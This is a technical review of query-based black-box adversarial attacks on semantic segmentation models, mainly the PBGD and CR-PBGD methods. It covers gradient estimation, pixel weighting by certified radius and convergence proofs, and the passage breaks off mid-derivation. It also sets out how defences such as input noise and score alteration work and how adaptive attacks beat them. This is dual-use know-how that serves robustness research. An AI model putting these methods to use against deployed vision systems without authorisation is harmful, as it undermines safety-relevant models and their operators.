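By "stable", Qu and colleagues mean that the length of the estimate has a limit that doesn't depend on γ. The proof is short. The two query points are 2γ apart, so if L is Lipschitz with constant C, the losses there differ by at most 2γC. The estimate multiplies this difference by N/2γ and by a vector of length 1:

‖estimate‖ = (N/2γ) · |L(δ + γu) − L(δ − γu)| ≤ (N/2γ) · 2γC = NC

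This argument works in any lp norm, because it uses only the length of u. It therefore survives the error about spheres.

The one-point estimate has no such limit, because its length, (N/γ)·L(δ + γu), grows as 1/γ. On a reduced Cityscapes image with an average cross-entropy of 0.2 per pixel, the total loss is about 105,000, so at γ = 1 the estimate has a length of about 55 billion.

An estimate within the limit of NC can still be far too long. For a linear loss, C is the length of the gradient, ‖a‖, so the limit is N = 524,288 times the correct length. An estimate comes near the limit only if u happens to line up with the gradient. The squared length averages N‖a‖², so a typical estimate is √N, or about 724, times too long. The squared error averages (N − 1)‖a‖². In the earlier example with two values, the gradient (2, 3) has squared length 13, and each of the two estimates misses it by a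 squared distance of 13, which matches this formula.

A single two-point estimate of a linear loss's gradient is never closer to the gradient than the zero vector is. Its squared error is ‖a‖² + N(N − 2)(a·u)², which is at least the zero vector's squared error, ‖a‖², when N is 2 or more. Berahas and colleagues found the same with Gaussian directions. They estimated the gradient of a linear function of 32 variables 10,000 times, and with one direction per estimate the error was never smaller than the gradient itself.

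NES is more stable than its "no" suggests. Its estimate is not strictly bounded, because a Gaussian vector has no maximum length, but that length barely varies when the vector has as many dimensions as an image. Averaging 50 mirrored pairs also makes the error about seven times smaller than that of a single two-point estimate.

### What two queries buy

The cosine of the angle between an estimate and the gradient shows how much of a step goes uphill. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a linear loss, the two-point estimate lies along u or −u, so the cosine is |a·u|/‖a‖. Its square averages 1/N, so a typical cosine is about 1/√N. For an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, that is 1/724, or about 0.0014. Counting three colour values per pixel lowers it to about 0.0008.

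Averaging k independent pairs raises the typical cosine to about √(k/(N + k − 1)). The next table applies this formula to N = 524,288:

| Pairs averaged | Queries | Typical cosine | Angle to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0014 | 89.9° |
| 50 | 100 | 0.0098 | 89.4° |
| 15,000 | 30,000 | 0.17 | 80° |
| 174,762 | 349,524 | 0.5 | 60° |
| 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 0.71 | 45° |

Perpendicular directions do a little better, reaching the exact gradient of a linear loss in the last row.

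Berahas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under a stricter requirement, that the error be at most a fixed fraction of the gradient's length. They prove that the number of random directions must then grow in proportion to the number of variables. In their test with 32 variables, 128 directions brought the error below half the gradient's length only about half the time.

An attacker can still make progress with inaccurate gradient estimates, however, because over many steps the random parts partly cancel and the uphill parts add up. If the loss is linear and the path stays within the budget, many small steps along separate estimates end at the same place as one large step along their average. After 15,000 rounds, PBGD's default, the final perturbation would have a cosine of about 0.17 with the gradient. On a linear loss with an l2 budget, it would gain about 17% as much as a white-box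 attack.

Curvature changes the calculation, because a step that is too long can overshoot. Suppose the loss is smooth with constant H. A step αg along an estimate g then raises the loss by at least

α(a·g) − (H/2)α²‖g‖²

With the exact gradient a, the best step size is 1/H and the guaranteed gain is ‖a‖²/2H. With a two-point estimate g, a·g averages ‖a‖² but ‖g‖² averages N‖a‖², so the best step size and the guaranteed average gain are both N times smaller. But the estimate takes 2 queries and the exact gradient takes 2N, so the guaranteed average gain per query is the same.

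With k independent pairs per step, the gain per query is proportional to 1/(N + k − 1). Raising k from 1 to 50 lowers this gain by about 0.01% on a reduced Cityscapes image. An attack that makes 100 queries per round can therefore be about as efficient as one that makes 2, as long as each uses a suitable step size.

Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions have no theoretical or practical advantage over finite differences in standard methods such as line search, which picks each step's length by testing several. Attackers still have reasons to prefer random directions. PBGD's 30,000 queries are far too few to estimate one full gradient by coordinate differences. Also, H describes the loss's sharpest curvature in any direction. If the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, random steps mostly avoid them, and many rough steps can work better than fewer accurate ones.

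*The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) studies the trade-off between taking many noisy steps and taking fewer, more careful ones with a fixed number of queries. It finds that how the queries are combined matters. ZO-Align, a method that avoids querying redundant directions, outperforms every single-query scheme on strongly convex problems (bowl-shaped ones with at least some curvature everywhere) and on stochastic ones. Attacks on segmentation models don't fit either description well.

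### Noise and rounding

So far the attacker has received exact loss values. The estimator multiplies any error in their difference by N/2γ, so the error in the estimate grows as γ shrinks. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.72 gave an estimate of length 7.2 at γ = 0.1. If the two losses are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, that length is off by 0.2. At γ = 0.01 the correct length is still 7.2, but the same errors shift it by 2. For a reduced Cityscapes image, N/2γ is 262,144 even at γ = 1.

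How small γ can be depends on whether the two answers share the same error. Akhavan and colleagues treat both cases. Identical errors cancel when the answers are subtracted, so γ can be as small as the attacker likes. Otherwise, γ has to stay fairly large, and the regret bound for convex losses gains a term that grows as T^(3/4), faster than the usual √T.

A larger γ reduces the effect of noise but increases the bias. When each loss value is wrong by at most e, Berahas and colleagues bound the error of coordinate differences by √n·(Mγ²/6 + e/γ), where n is the number of variables. They choose γ = ∛(6e/M), which makes the two terms equal. For directions drawn from a sphere, they choose γ = ∛(ne/M), which also grows with n.

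Image formats set another lower limit on γ. If the attacker must submit 8-bit images, each value is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of less than half a step is lost. A random direction spreads γ over all 1.57 million values, so a typical value changes by γ/1,254 on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting from an 8-bit image with γ = 1, about 1.4% of the changes survive rounding. With γ = 0.5, only one or two values in the whole image change. For a typical change to reach half a step, γ must be about 2.5, a quarter of the default l2 budget of 10. Qu and colleagues don't list γ among their experimental settings, so their results don't show how the attack would perform under this limit.

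Rounded scores do less harm than rounded images. If the model returns probabilities to three decimals, the rounding errors differ from pixel to pixel and largely cancel when the loss is summed. If a probability of 0.9 is typical, the total loss is off by about 0.2. But if a pixel's true label has a probability below 0.0005, the model returns 0, the cross-entropy is infinite, and the attacker has to substitute a small positive number.

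With label-only access, the attacker can use the number of wrong pixels as the loss. This count changes in whole numbers, so it isn't Lipschitz and the bound NC no longer applies. If the two queries give equal counts, the gradient estimate is zero. If the counts differ by even one pixel, the estimate has length at least N/(2γ). Shrinking γ makes zero estimates more common and nonzero ones larger. The problem is a little milder in segmentation because, with half a million pixels, many are close to a boundary between labels. A moderate γ flips enough of them for the change in the count to give a rough slope.

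### Noise as a defence

A defender can add such errors on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) found that adding a little random noise to each submitted image neutralised most of the eight query-based attacks tested, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same idea and argued that earlier work had overestimated how well small noise works.

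The defender's noise works by separating the two query points, since each query gets fresh noise. Let μ be the typical change the attacker makes to each value, which is γ/√N for a direction from the l2 sphere, and let ν be the typical change the defender adds. The difference between the two answers combines a slope measured over a distance proportional to μ with a random term proportional to ν.

Qin and colleagues prove a convergence bound for Lipschitz losses in which the number of queries is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν/μ is the ratio of the noise to the attacker's own step. Compared with no noise, noise as large as the step multiplies this number by about 6, and noise 20 times as large multiplies it by more than 800. Because this is an upper bound on the queries the attacker needs, its growth is consistent with a slower attack but doesn't prove that the attack slows down. The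 evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

The experiments tested image classifiers with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, noise with ν = 0.02 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier from 74.9% to 73.0%. It raised the failure rate of NES from 0% to 24.5%, and successful NES attacks took about 3,000 queries instead of 1,000. The failure rate of the Bandit attack, which reuses earlier gradient estimates, rose from 2% to 53.6%. Square attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image, still succeeded on about 90% of images.

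In these tests, the attacker knew about the defence and could adjust to it by repeating each query and averaging the answers, or by increasing μ. With μ fixed at 0.001, repeating each query ten times and allowing ten times as many queries in total lowered the failure rate of NES on ImageNet only from 76% to 69%. When the total stayed at 10,000, the failure rate rose slightly because the attack took fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, NES almost never failed once μ was increased to match the defender's 0.01. But a large μ makes the estimate less accurate, and on ImageNet, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

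For PBGD on a reduced Cityscapes image, matching noise of ν = 0.02 would require γ = 25. That is two and a half times the default l2 budget, although each value would typically change by only 0.02, well within the l-infinity budget. The attacker may query images outside the budget, since only the final perturbation has to respect it, but the smoothed loss would then average over images far more distorted than the one the attacker is trying to find.

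### Defences that change the scores

Later defences alter the scores instead of the image and keep the predicted label the same. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), published in 2022, divides the range of the loss into intervals and reverses its slope within each one. An attacker can beat the simplest version by moving in the opposite direction. A later version mixes rising and falling segments. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) defeated this version in *Dashed Line Defense* by switching direction whenever progress stalled. This lowered the defended ImageNet classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

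Fu and colleagues' own defence cuts each interval into thin stripes. The returned loss rises with the true loss in every second stripe and falls in the others, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move. They report that it held up better than AAA and input noise, even against the strongest adaptive attack they tried. It does nothing against label-only attacks. The returned loss never differs from the true loss by more than the interval's length, τ, so the difference between two returned losses is off by at most 2τ. An attacker who increases γ until the true difference is much larger than 2τ should be able to recover the slope, but with more bias.

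*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the model's logits, the raw outputs that it converts to probabilities, by a random factor. All logits for an image share the factor, so their order doesn't change, but the model's confidence varies from query to query.

The newest of these defences is deterministic. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* argues that attackers can average random noise away, and instead chooses the returned scores so that the gradient they imply points away from the true one. It compares the defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1,000 queries per image and an l-infinity budget of 0.05:

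| Defence | Bandit succeeds | Square succeeds | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.4% | – |
| Noise on the image | 41.5% | 80.5% | 1% |
| Noise on the logits | 47.7% | 64.1% | 0.6% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 25.1% | 47.3% | 0% |
| AAA | 38.1% | 43.4% | 0.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 28.1% | 30.7% | 0% |

Every defence weakened Bandit, which estimates gradients as PBGD does, more than it weakened Square. The differences narrowed when attackers adapted to the defence. On an ImageNet classifier, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 40.5% of images under AAA, 36.2% under Random Logit Scaling and 30.1% under Gradient Confusion.

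The paper also reports the angle between the exposed gradient and the true one. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from 24.5° to 84.4° and was often around 50°. Because these angles are all below 90°, an attacker taking small steps along the exposed gradient would still make progress, at about 64% of the normal rate for an angle of 50°. More queries could make up for the slower progress, but the tests stopped at 1,000, one thirtieth of PBGD's default.

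All these tests used classifiers, and some of the defences would work better on segmentation models than others. Noise on the image shifts every pixel's loss, so it should disturb the total much as it disturbs a classifier's loss. Independent noise on each pixel's scores would partly cancel in the sum. Gradient Confusion solves an optimisation problem for every answer, and on ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to limit computation. It would need much more computation for a segmentation model, which returns half a million rows of probabilities per query.

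## The attack loop and its pixel weights

PBGD repeats the PGD step with the two-point estimate in place of the gradient. In the version that Qu and colleagues publish, the attacker starts from the unaltered image, with δ = 0, and runs this round T times:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Query the model at δ + γu and δ − γu, and compute the loss from each answer.
3. Form the two-point estimate g from the difference between the losses.
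4. Step to δ + αg.
5. Project the result back onto the budget.

The attacker then uses the last δ. The attacker never checks whether a step helped, because the queries are at points on either side of δ and never at δ itself. The attack can therefore end on a worse perturbation than an earlier one.

The average of the two losses is close to the loss at δ, because the slope raises one loss and lowers the other by nearly the same amount. In the earlier example with L = δ₁² + 3δ₂, the losses at the two query points were 1.3636 and 0.6436. Their average is 1.0036, and the loss at δ = (1, 0) is 1. An attacker could use these averages to keep the best perturbation so far without extra queries, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

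### Projecting onto the budget

In symbols, the l-infinity projection is

δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε)

and the l2 projection is

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

If the absolute changes add up to more than ε, the l1 projection subtracts the same amount λ from each of them, sets any change smaller than λ to zero, and keeps the signs. The attacker chooses λ so that the remaining absolute changes add up to exactly ε. For (0.9, −0.5, 0.1) and a budget of 1, λ is 0.2 and the result is (0.7, −0.3, 0). Scaling all three values down would also meet the budget, but it would move the perturbation by 0.34 instead of 0.3, so the result wouldn't be the nearest one. Because small changes drop to zero, an l1 budget tends to concentrate the perturbation on fewer values.

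The two-value example shows how much the norm matters. From δ = (1, 0), the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) gave the estimate (4.32, 5.76). With a step size of 0.1, the attacker moves to (1.432, 0.576), which is outside a budget of 1 in all three norms:

| Budget of 1 in | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, 0.576) | 2.73 |
| l2 | (0.928, 0.373) | 1.98 |
| l1 | (0.928, 0.072) | 1.08 |

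The gain from a round depends heavily on which direction is drawn. Under the l2 budget, one round raises the loss from 1 to 1.98. The exact gradient, (2, 3), would have raised it only to 1.67 with the same step size. The estimate raised it more because it happens to be about twice as long as the gradient. The other direction in the example, (0.8, −0.6), gave the estimate (−0.32, 0.24), which leads to the point (0.968, 0.024). This point needs no projection and has a loss of 1.009.

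A round can also lower the loss. The highest loss within the l2 budget is 3, at (0, 1). An attacker who starts a round there and draws (0.6, 0.8) steps to (0.288, 1.384), and the projection brings this back to (0.204, 0.979), where the loss is 2.98. The estimate points in a direction that increases the loss, but the projection cancels the useful part of the step and keeps some of the sideways part. With a fixed step size, PBGD therefore keeps moving around near the best perturbation instead of settling there. Smaller steps reduce this movement but make the loss rise more slowly.

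Qu and colleagues write the projection in two ways. Their algorithms project onto the lp budget, but an appendix on white-box PGD describes a "Clip" that limits each value to the range from −ε to ε for all three norms. Taken literally, this would remove the l2 budget, because their white-box default for it is 1.5 and no value on a scale from 0 to 1 can change by more than 1. The notation is probably just loose, since their results do depend on the l2 budget.

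### Valid pixel values

Every value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1, a limit the published algorithms leave out. For the l-infinity norm, the attacker can easily enforce it by clipping each δᵢ to the range from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ), where xᵢ is the original value. The result is still the nearest allowed perturbation.

For the l2 norm, an attacker can scale the perturbation and then clip it. Clipping only shrinks the changes, so the perturbation stays within the budget but may not use all of it. Suppose a step lands on (2, 2), the budget is 1 and the first value can rise by at most 0.5. Scaling gives (0.71, 0.71) and clipping then gives (0.5, 0.71), which has length 0.87. The nearest allowed point is (0.5, 0.87), which uses the whole budget.

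The query points lie a distance γ from δ, so they can be outside the budget even when δ is inside. In the example, δ = (1, 0) is on the edge of the l2 budget, and the query point (1.06, 0.08) is outside it, with length 1.063. An attacker can accept this because only the final perturbation has to respect the budget.

Queries with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 cause more trouble, because an image file can't store them. If a value is already at 1, saving the image resets it to 1 in whichever of the two queries would raise it. The two images then differ at that value by half as much as they should, and for a linear loss the average estimate of its slope is half the true slope. Overexposed skies and black shadows contain many values at the limits of the range.

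### Step length

In their white-box tests, Qu and colleagues take the sign of the gradient for the l-infinity norm and divide the gradient by its length for the other two norms, so the step size alone determines how far each step moves the image. PBGD instead multiplies the raw gradient estimate by a fixed α, so the distance also depends on the scale of the loss.

If the steps are far longer than the budget, the projection keeps little of the previous δ, and each round nearly restarts in a new random direction. If the steps are far too short, 15,000 rounds may not use up the budget. The convergence theorem gives a step size, but it depends on the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which the attacker doesn't know.

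The published formulas also leave the scale of the loss ambiguous. Qu and colleagues define the plain attack loss as a sum over pixels but divide the weighted loss of CR-PBGD by N. With the same α on a reduced Cityscapes image, CR-PBGD would take steps about half a million times shorter than PBGD. Both attacks lowered pixel accuracy in the experiments, so the code presumably puts both losses on the same scale.

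### The certified radius

CR-PBGD runs the same loop but multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy loss by a weight, which is meant to be larger for pixels that are easier to flip. Qu and colleagues measure how easily a pixel flips with the certified radius, which defenders developed to prove that a model resists small perturbations.

The certificate comes from a technique called randomized smoothing. The defender replaces the model F with its average over random noise:

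G(x) = E[F(x + β)]

The entries of β are independent draws from a bell curve of width σ. The earlier smoothing averaged the loss over a ball to make a gradient available, whereas this one averages the model's probabilities. For a given pixel, let p be the highest probability in G's row. If p is above one half, G keeps the same label for that pixel under every perturbation of the image whose l2 length is below

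radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.25, a pixel whose top label has a probability of 0.84 has a radius of about 0.25. The perturbation can change any part of the image, not just that pixel.

The proof depends on a lemma that Qu and colleagues take from Salman and colleagues' work on smoothed classifiers. For any function with values between 0 and 1, averaging over the noise and then applying Φ⁻¹ gives a function that is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. For example, if a function of one variable is 0 below x = 0 and 1 above it, its noisy average is Φ(x/σ). Applying Φ⁻¹ gives x/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ, which is the steepest slope the lemma allows.

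Suppose a pixel's top label has probability p and some other label has probability q. A perturbation of length d can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(q) by at most d/σ. The top label stays on top as long as the first quantity still exceeds the second, which is certain if

d < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The probabilities in a row add up to 1, so q is at most 1 − p. Because the bell curve is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), so the bound is at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

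The last step reduces the radius. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06, the full formula gives 0.28 and the short one 0.25. When no label has a probability of at least one half, which can easily happen with ADE20K's 150 labels, the short formula gives a negative number, even though the pixel may have a positive radius.

Qu and colleagues define the certified radius for a correctly labelled pixel, but their formula uses the top label even when that label is wrong. Once the attack has flipped a pixel's label, the formula measures how robust the wrong label is.

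### An estimate without a guarantee

An attacker can average over only a finite number of noisy images, so Qu and colleagues use M = 8 and treat the average score as an estimate of a lower bound on p. An average of eight draws is often above the true value, so it isn't a certified lower bound.

A real certificate for a segmentation model requires far more care. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) presents SegCertify, an algorithm that uses one set of noisy images to guess each pixel's top label and another to count how often that label comes up. It then runs a statistical test of whether the label's probability exceeds a threshold. Because there is one test per pixel, a few would pass by luck, so SegCertify requires stronger evidence for each. It gives no label to pixels that fail. On Cityscapes, SegCertify certified up to 88% of pixels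 as correct.

Eight samples are too few for such a test. If a defender wants at most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate on a reduced Cityscapes image, the simplest correction allows each of the 524,288 tests an error probability of about two in a billion. Even if a label comes up every time, the defender then needs 29 noisy images to show that its probability is above one half.

Fischer and colleagues' work also contradicts Qu and colleagues' claim that no certification method existed for segmentation models. Qu and colleagues themselves later test SegCertify as a defence.

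An attacker doesn't need the guarantee, and Qu and colleagues state that they need only the order of the radii. Because every pixel has the same σ and Φ⁻¹ increases with p, ranking pixels by radius gives the same order as simply ranking them by their average top score.

The noise is also very weak. With σ = 0.001, it typically changes a value by a quarter of one step on the 256-level brightness scale. If the attacker must submit 8-bit images, only about 5% of the values change. The average score should therefore be close to the model's ordinary confidence, which the attacker already gets from the two queries in every round.

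Defenders use much more noise. The radius scales with σ, but more noise also blurs the image and lowers p. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) describes this as a trade-off between the amount of noise and the level of certification. For an attacker, heavy noise would make the ranking describe the smoothed model instead of the model under attack. Qu and colleagues found that their white-box attack performed about equally well over a range of small σ but worse at larger values.

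The attack uses the l2 radius for l1 and l-infinity budgets too. The stated reason is that a pixel with a larger l2 radius also has larger radii in the other norms. The inequalities between norms guarantee only that a pixel with an l2 radius of r has an l1 radius of at least r and an l-infinity radius of at least r/√N. Ranking pixels by these lower bounds gives the same order as ranking them by l2 radius, but their true l1 and l-infinity radii may follow a different order.

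### Weights and queries

The weight of a pixel with radius r is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(a·r + b))

with a = 2 and b = −4 by default. Qu and colleagues describe the weight as falling exponentially with the radius, but the curve is flat at first:

| Radius | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The weight falls slowly at first, halving by a radius of about 2, and then almost exponentially. Qu and colleagues present the formula as one of many possible forms and say it isn't optimal.

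The attacker recalculates the weights every INT rounds and reuses them in between. Both queries in a pair use the same weights, so the two-point estimator works as before, with the weighted loss in place of L. However, each recalculation changes the loss that the attacker maximizes.

PBGD makes 2T queries. CR-PBGD adds M noisy queries every INT rounds, for a total of

2T + MT/INT

In the black-box tests, M = 8 and INT = 16, so the total is 2.5T queries. For 15,000 rounds, that is 37,500 queries instead of 30,000. When Qu and colleagues compare the two attacks, they give PBGD 1.25T rounds so that both use the same number of queries.

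### Why favour fragile pixels?

The pixel weights are meant to focus a limited perturbation budget on pixels the attack can flip. If one pixel flips under a perturbation of length 0.3 and another only at length 5, an attacker with a budget of 1 should work on the first. Using any of the budget to lower the second pixel's confidence raises the loss but produces no error. Qu and colleagues therefore expect the attack to flip more pixels across an image if it leaves the ones that are hardest to flip alone.

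Their white-box tests support this. CR-PGD is ordinary PGD with the weighted loss and exact gradients. With an l2 budget of 1.5, it left fewer pixels correct than PGD on all three datasets:

| Dataset and model | No attack | PGD | CR-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | 94.4% | 39.7% | 30.9% |
| Cityscapes, HRNet | 95.2% | 58.1% | 50.7% |
| ADE20K, PSANet | 79.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% |

Qu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 13.9% over PGD in reducing pixel accuracy, across all models, datasets, norms and budgets. The gain was 9.4% in one of their examples and 53.8% in another. The extra computation raised the time per image only from 3.6 to 4.0 seconds.

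The weights also helped a one-step version of PGD, known as FGSM, but only slightly. On Pascal VOC they lowered pixel accuracy by a further 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the norm. (The Cityscapes figures for plain FGSM in the same comparison are identical to PGD's l1 results on the three datasets, so they look like a copying error.)

Another test replaced the radii from randomized smoothing with estimates from CLEVER, a method that samples how steeply the model's output changes. With a moderate number of samples, the attack left 35.4% of pixels correct on Pascal VOC, compared with 30.9% with randomized smoothing. With very few samples, it left 41.6% correct, making it a weaker attack than PGD without weights. Poor radii can therefore weaken the attack, which suggests that the weights affected the results in this test.

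Qu and colleagues also found that, on ten images from Pascal VOC, CR-PGD made most of its changes at pixels with small radii, while PGD mostly changed pixels with larger radii. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a segmentation network uses a wide area of the image to label each pixel, so changing a pixel with a small radius may not flip its label.

### Other ways to weight pixels

Among correctly classified pixels, cross-entropy already gives more weight to fragile ones than to sturdy ones. Its more serious fault is that it gives misclassified pixels even more weight. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) makes this case using bounds on the size of each pixel's contribution to the gradient. With two labels, that size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the true label, so it is close to 0 for pixels classified correctly with high confidence and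 greatest for those misclassified with high confidence.

The attack replaces cross-entropy with the Tsallis cross-entropy family of losses, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by p^(1−q), where p is the model's probability for the correct class. With q = 1 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and lower values of q shift the attack towards pixels that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. For q below 1, the gradient is largest near p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), according to the paper's analysis. This is 1/2 for q = 0 and 2/3 for q = −1.

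The next table compares the two kinds of weight for a pixel with two possible labels. The radius weights use σ = 1, because the published σ would make them nearly equal:

| Probability of true label | Cross-entropy | With radius weight | With Tsallis weight, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
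| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Both methods reduce the influence of the confidently mislabelled pixel in the last row. The radius formula does so because it treats confident mistakes and confident correct answers the same way. The methods differ on the first-row pixel, which the radius weight suppresses further and the Tsallis weight leaves almost unchanged.

An older method, *SegPGD* (2022), avoids the problem by checking directly which pixels are mislabelled. It gives most of the weight to correctly labelled pixels at the start of the attack and increases the weight of the mislabelled ones as it proceeds. According to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the weights change because most pixels are still correct and worth attacking early on, but few correct pixels are left towards the end.

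Recent studies differ on which correct pixels should come first. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) side with Qu and colleagues. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises this threshold at every step, to 0.91 after one step and above 0.99 after five. The idea is that errors spread from low-confidence pixels to their neighbours, because the network uses each region to interpret the next. On Pascal VOC, EroSeg lowered mIoU to below 3% in ten steps and outperformed PGD, SegPGD and two other attacks. It also gives extra weight to foreground objects, so the confidence threshold may not explain all of the improvement.

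Matyasko and colleagues use the opposite order, starting with q below 0, which emphasises confident, correct pixels, and moving towards ordinary cross-entropy by the end. With 300 steps per attack, their schedule had the best average rank among six methods on Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K. They also found that the best fixed q depended on the dataset, the model and the budget.

Neither paper compares its attack with the other's or with CR-PGD. Their results may be compatible. A small budget can flip only fragile pixels, while a large budget and many steps can also flip sturdy ones, so starting on those early may help. The case for shifting effort away from pixels that are already misclassified is stronger than the case for attacking either fragile or sturdy pixels first. All these tests gave the attacker exact gradients, and PBGD may not benefit in the same way because its gradient estimates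 are noisy.

### The weights at the published settings

Qu and colleagues' default settings raise a problem, because they make the weights almost equal. With σ = 0.001, a pixel with a top score of 0.99 has a radius of 0.0023. The highest score below 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 0.99999994, and its radius is only 0.0053. The weight formula needs radii of around 2 to make much difference:

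| Average top score | Radius | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.9820 |
| 0.99 | 0.0023 | 0.9819 |
| 0.99999994 | 0.0053 | 0.9818 |
| exactly 1 | infinite | 0 |

The most fragile pixel thus gets only 0.02% more weight than a very confident one. A factor of 0.98 on every pixel doesn't affect white-box PGD, because PGD rescales the gradient, but it shortens PBGD's steps by 2%.

The last row is the exception. If the model's score for a label is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the radius becomes infinite and the pixel drops out of the loss until the next recalculation. This happens when the label's logit exceeds all the others by about 17. Dropping a correct pixel this way has little effect on the attack, since its cross-entropy gradient is almost zero, and Song and colleagues found that attacking correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had minimal effect. Dropping a mislabelled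 pixel could help, because cross-entropy would otherwise keep counting a pixel that is already wrong. At the published settings, the weights would therefore act as a switch that turns off the most firmly mislabelled pixels. This resembles the masked losses that Matyasko and colleagues use as a baseline, and it could explain some of the gain over PGD.

Qu and colleagues tried nine combinations of a and b on each dataset, and the white-box attack left a pixel accuracy of 28.3% to 38.1% on Pascal VOC, 50.7% to 56.5% on Cityscapes and 14.4% to 20.0% on ADE20K. Two of the ADE20K settings left more accuracy than PGD without weights, which left 18.2%. Tiny radii don't explain this variation. If the radii are tiny, changing a has almost no effect, changing b multiplies all the weights by nearly the same factor, and the switch works the same way for every setting, so accuracy should hardly vary.

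These differences suggest that the radii in the experiments were much larger than the formula gives. For example, leaving out the factor σ would produce radii from 0 to about 5 and weights from 0.98 down to 0.001. The paper mentions no such rescaling, so it is unclear whether CR-PGD's gain comes from favouring fragile pixels, ignoring firmly mislabelled ones, or both. The same doubt applies to CR-PBGD, which uses the same σ, a and b. Qu and colleagues released their code as CR_Attack, and printing the radii and weights during a run would show which explanation is right. The code should also contain the missing value of γ.

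## The convergence theorem and the known rates

Qu and colleagues prove that PBGD's average shortfall from the best possible perturbation approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, provided the loss has a suitable shape. Their proof combines a 2003 argument about distances with the two-point estimate and the smoothed loss.

### Regret

Optimisation theory usually minimises a convex function f. Maximising a concave function is the same problem with the sign reversed, so for an attacker f = −L. If δₜ is the perturbation in round t and δ* is the best fixed perturbation within the budget, the regret after T rounds is

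Regret(T) = f(δ₁) + … + f(δ_T) − T·f(δ*)

Suppose the highest possible attack loss is 3 and an attack reaches losses of 1, 2, 2.5 and 3 in four rounds. The shortfalls are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the regret is 3.5 and the average regret is 0.875.

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means the average regret tends to zero. The exponent of T determines how fast the average falls. Halving it takes four times as many rounds if regret grows as √T, and sixteen times as many if regret grows as T^(3/4).

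When f is convex, low regret also yields a good perturbation, namely the average of δ₁ to δ_T. This average lies within the budget, and f at that point is at most the mean of f over the T rounds, so it exceeds the minimum of f within the budget by at most Regret(T)/T. PBGD returns the last perturbation instead, and a regret bound doesn't limit how bad that perturbation can be, because a single poor round hardly changes the mean.

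### The distance argument

With exact gradients, projected gradient descent has regret of order √T. Zinkevich proved this in 2003, and *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2024) gives a short version of the proof. The proof uses the distance from the current perturbation to δ*. When the perturbation is much worse than δ*, a suitably short step against the gradient moves it closer. The distance can't fall below zero, so the perturbation can't be much worse than δ* too often.

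Let gₜ be the gradient in round t, so that the next perturbation is δₜ₊₁ = Proj(δₜ − αgₜ). Projecting onto a convex budget never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

‖δₜ₊₁ − δ*‖² ≤ ‖δₜ − αgₜ − δ*‖² = ‖δₜ − δ*‖² − 2α gₜ·(δₜ − δ*) + α²‖gₜ‖²

Rearranging gives

gₜ·(δₜ − δ*) ≤ (‖δₜ − δ*‖² − ‖δₜ₊₁ − δ*‖²)/2α + α‖gₜ‖²/2

Now add up all T rounds. The distance at the end of one round is the distance at the start of the next, so all the distances cancel except the first and the last. Let D be the distance from the starting point to δ*, and let G be a limit on the length of the gradients. Then

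Σ gₜ·(δₜ − δ*) ≤ D²/2α + αTG²/2

A convex function never lies below its tangents, so f(δₜ) − f(δ*) is at most gₜ·(δₜ − δ*). The regret is therefore at most the right-hand side. Long steps shrink the first term and short steps shrink the second. The two are equal at α = D/(G√T), which gives

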